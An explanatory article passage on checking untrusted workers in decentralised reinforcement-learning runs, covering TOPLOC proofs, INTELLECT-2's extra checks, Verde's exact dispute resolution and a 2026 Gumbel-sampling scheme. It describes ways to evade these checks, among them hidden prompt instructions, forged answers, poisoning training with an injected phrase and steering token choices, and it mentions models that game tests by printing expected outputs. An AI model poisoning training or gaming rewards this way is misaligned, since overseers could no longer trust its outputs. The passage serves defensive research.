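TOPLOC uses the largest entries because rounding affects them least. A small entry often results from two large numbers nearly cancelling, so a tiny error in either can change it completely. Ong and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts and compared the exponents, which set the rough size of each number. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the top 128 entries, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

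### Recomputing the answer in one pass

Generating text is slow because each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to run once per token. The validator already has the whole answer, so it can run the model on all the tokens at once. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, this can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer.

The validator finds its own 128 largest entries and evaluates the worker's polynomial at their positions. At a position that wasn't on the worker's list, the polynomial gives an arbitrary number, which will usually count as a mismatch. For the 16-bit format used in INTELLECT-2, Ong and colleagues reject a proof if any of these is true:

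- More than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.
- Where the exponents match, the mantissas (the remaining digits, here a number from 0 to 127) differ by more than 10 on average.
- The median difference between those mantissas is more than 8.

The tests left a wide gap between honest and altered computations:

| What the worker ran | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, on different graphics cards or with different attention software | at most 28 |
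| The right model, with an extra instruction hidden in the prompt | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

The check accepted every honest computation and rejected every altered one. But Ong and colleagues set the limits after seeing the errors in some of these experiments, so the absence of false alarms isn't an independent result. They tested 1,200 answers for each hardware combination. Even in a fresh test, zero false alarms in 1,200 answers would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.25%, which matters if one rejection can cost an honest volunteer a deposit. The answers were also only 512 tokens long, while INTELLECT-2 requested up to 10,000. Rounding errors grow over the course of an answer, though only moderately in these tests.

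The method adds little overhead. Making the proofs slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1%, and the proof for a 10,000-token answer takes up about 81 KB. Ong and colleagues report that checking takes 81 milliseconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. zkLLM, a cryptographic method, took 986 seconds to make a proof and another 803 seconds to check it.

TOPLOC has trouble detecting small changes, such as slight fine-tuning or a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. It also doesn't check who or what chose the tokens. A worker can write an answer by hand or with a small model, then run the right model over the text once to get a valid proof. So TOPLOC alone would accept the irrelevant phrase that Blagoev and colleagues spread through decentralised GRPO.

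### The other checks

INTELLECT-2 therefore combined TOPLOC with several simpler tests.

| Check | Cheat it answers |
|---|---|
| A formula fixes the prompts from the worker's address, the training step and the number of files already submitted | Choosing easy prompts or reusing solved ones |
| The probabilities of the chosen tokens must cluster near 1, with no second cluster near 0 | Writing with a small model and using the large one only for the proof |
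| An answer must reach the maximum length or end with a stop token whose probability is above 0.1 | Stopping early to save computation |
| Rewards and advantages must lie within set ranges | Reporting impossible values |
| The trainer's software must be able to load the file | Crashing the trainer |
| A rejected file leads to expulsion and slashing | Trying again until something passes |

The prompt rule also stops workers from choosing prompts freely, a freedom that made some attacks on decentralised GRPO so effective. In principle, a worker could create many addresses and register the one that leads to convenient prompts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what registration costs.

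The second check is weaker than testing every token separately, because an attacker's six-token phrase makes up only 0.12% of a 5,000-token answer and would hardly show as a cluster.

To save time, the validators checked only a random part of the submissions. Jaghouar and colleagues don't say what share was checked. If it were a tenth of all files, a penalty would deter a worker from cheating only if it were more than nine times what the worker saved by cheating. A saboteur who didn't care about money would get nine bad files through, on average, before the validators caught one.

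### What happened during the run

Jaghouar and colleagues ran their experiments over two weeks. Distributing the weights took 14 minutes on average. In the run with shorter answers, the first file arrived about 10 minutes later, and checking usually took less than a minute. Enough verified answers for a training step were ready after 22 minutes, or 29 in the run with longer answers. Each training step took 21 to 22 minutes, so checking didn't delay training. The model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8.

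The INTELLECT-2 paper doesn't report how many files the validators rejected, how many workers the system expelled, or whether any of the expelled workers were honest. The run is good evidence that the checks are fast enough, but it doesn't show how well they withstand an attack. Sabotage might also have been hard to recognise, since the team's trial runs sometimes collapsed without any attacker. A single faulty piece of compiled code probably caused one of these collapses.

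### Settling disputes exactly

Any tolerance for rounding also lets through some deliberate changes. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, remove the tolerance by making all machines produce identical bits. A client gives the same job to at least two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree about a training job, a referee with little computing power finds the error:

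1. Each provider sends hashes of the model's state at intervals during training. The referee finds the first interval in which the two diverge, and the providers rerun it with more frequent hashes until only one training step remains.
2. The providers send hashes for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
3. If the providers agree on the inputs to this operation but not on its result, the referee carries it out and rejects the provider whose result is wrong.

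With 20 saved states per round, the reruns add up to 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the original job, or about 5%. The referee reaches the right result if at least one provider is honest, but if all of them cheat in the same way, there is no dispute for it to settle.

Honest providers must always get the same result, but ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't guarantee this because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a machine rounds every result to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every graphics card add in the same order.

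This slows the computation because the cards can do less work in parallel. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, RepOps added 58% to the time for generating text on an A100 card and 218% on the older T4. Using two providers with A100s would therefore take about 3.2 times the normal amount of work, whereas TOPLOC adds roughly 1% to the worker's load, plus a single pass by the validator. RepOps also supported only 32-bit arithmetic on one card per machine. INTELLECT-2 used 16-bit arithmetic and a model too large for most single cards, so it couldn't simply have switched to RepOps.

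Exact recomputation with a fixed random seed would expose even a plausible false step such as 2 + 2 = 5. It would also expose swapped rewards if the providers duplicated the grading.

### Correct computation of a bad reward

Neither method tests whether the reward function measures the right thing, and nor does authenticating the link. If a maths dataset contains a wrong reference answer, every honest worker gives 0 to the correct solution, and a Verde referee would confirm the 0. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs earns a correctly computed 1 without solving the problem. Jaghouar and colleagues gave no credit for passing only some of the tests, to discourage the model from memorising the public ones. This makes the shortcut harder, but a program that cheats on every test still earns a 1.

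### Newer decentralised runs

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes a July 2025 project that generated data, without reinforcement learning, on more than 1,250 graphics cards. Each volunteer's machine held part of a large model, and Prime Intellect checked the machines with a second version of TOPLOC. Other groups have built their own systems. Templar Research's *grail-v0* is an open training network that pays participants and has its own verification pipeline. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated answers for one central trainer.

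Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, describe a run with a different kind of check. From 22 October to 2 November 2026, their open network, Reliquary, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on answers from 161 accounts. A central coordinator graded all the answers, so workers had no rewards to falsify.

The coordinator also fixed the randomness in advance by assigning a random number to each possible token at every position in an answer. The worker added these numbers to the model's scores and chose the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling and lets the trainer repeat the draw. Suppose that after "2 + 2 =" the model scores "4" at 5.0 and "5" at 2.0, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 5.3 and 3.1, so the worker should write "4". Small rounding differences change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal,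 so the machines don't need identical arithmetic.

If the worker writes "5" anyway, the gap is 2.2. The system tolerates gaps of up to 8, but it doesn't pay for the token, and the trainer uses its own choice, "4", as the training target. The false token remains only as context for the rest of the answer. The trainer replaced 1.21% of tokens this way in the run. Replacing tokens should make an attacker's phrase much harder to spread, though Fanucci and El Hassani didn't test such an attack.

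The system also rejects an answer if the worker's and trainer's choices agree at fewer than 90% of the positions where the model is uncertain. In tests, agreement was about 98.6% for honest 16-bit workers and about 85.5% for workers that had compressed the model to 4 bits. It was about 97% for workers that had compressed the model to 8 bits, which the system allows but pays less for.

Early in the run, the checks stopped a worker whose agreement fell as low as 58% and rejected eight groups of its answers. Fanucci and El Hassani can't say whether it was forging answers or malfunctioning. An earlier version of their software had misaligned the random numbers in 47.5% of honest answers on RTX 3090 cards, so a low score can also come from a bug.

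These results come from the network's own developers, and the defence has gaps. Some regrading happens only after the training step. It changed the rewards of 70 groups that had already influenced the model, although their workers weren't paid. A worker also knows the random numbers for the whole answer from the start, so he could steer the text towards a position where they favour the token he wants. The coordinator could prevent this by revealing each number only after the worker had committed to the preceding text, but workers would then have to contact the coordinator at every token.
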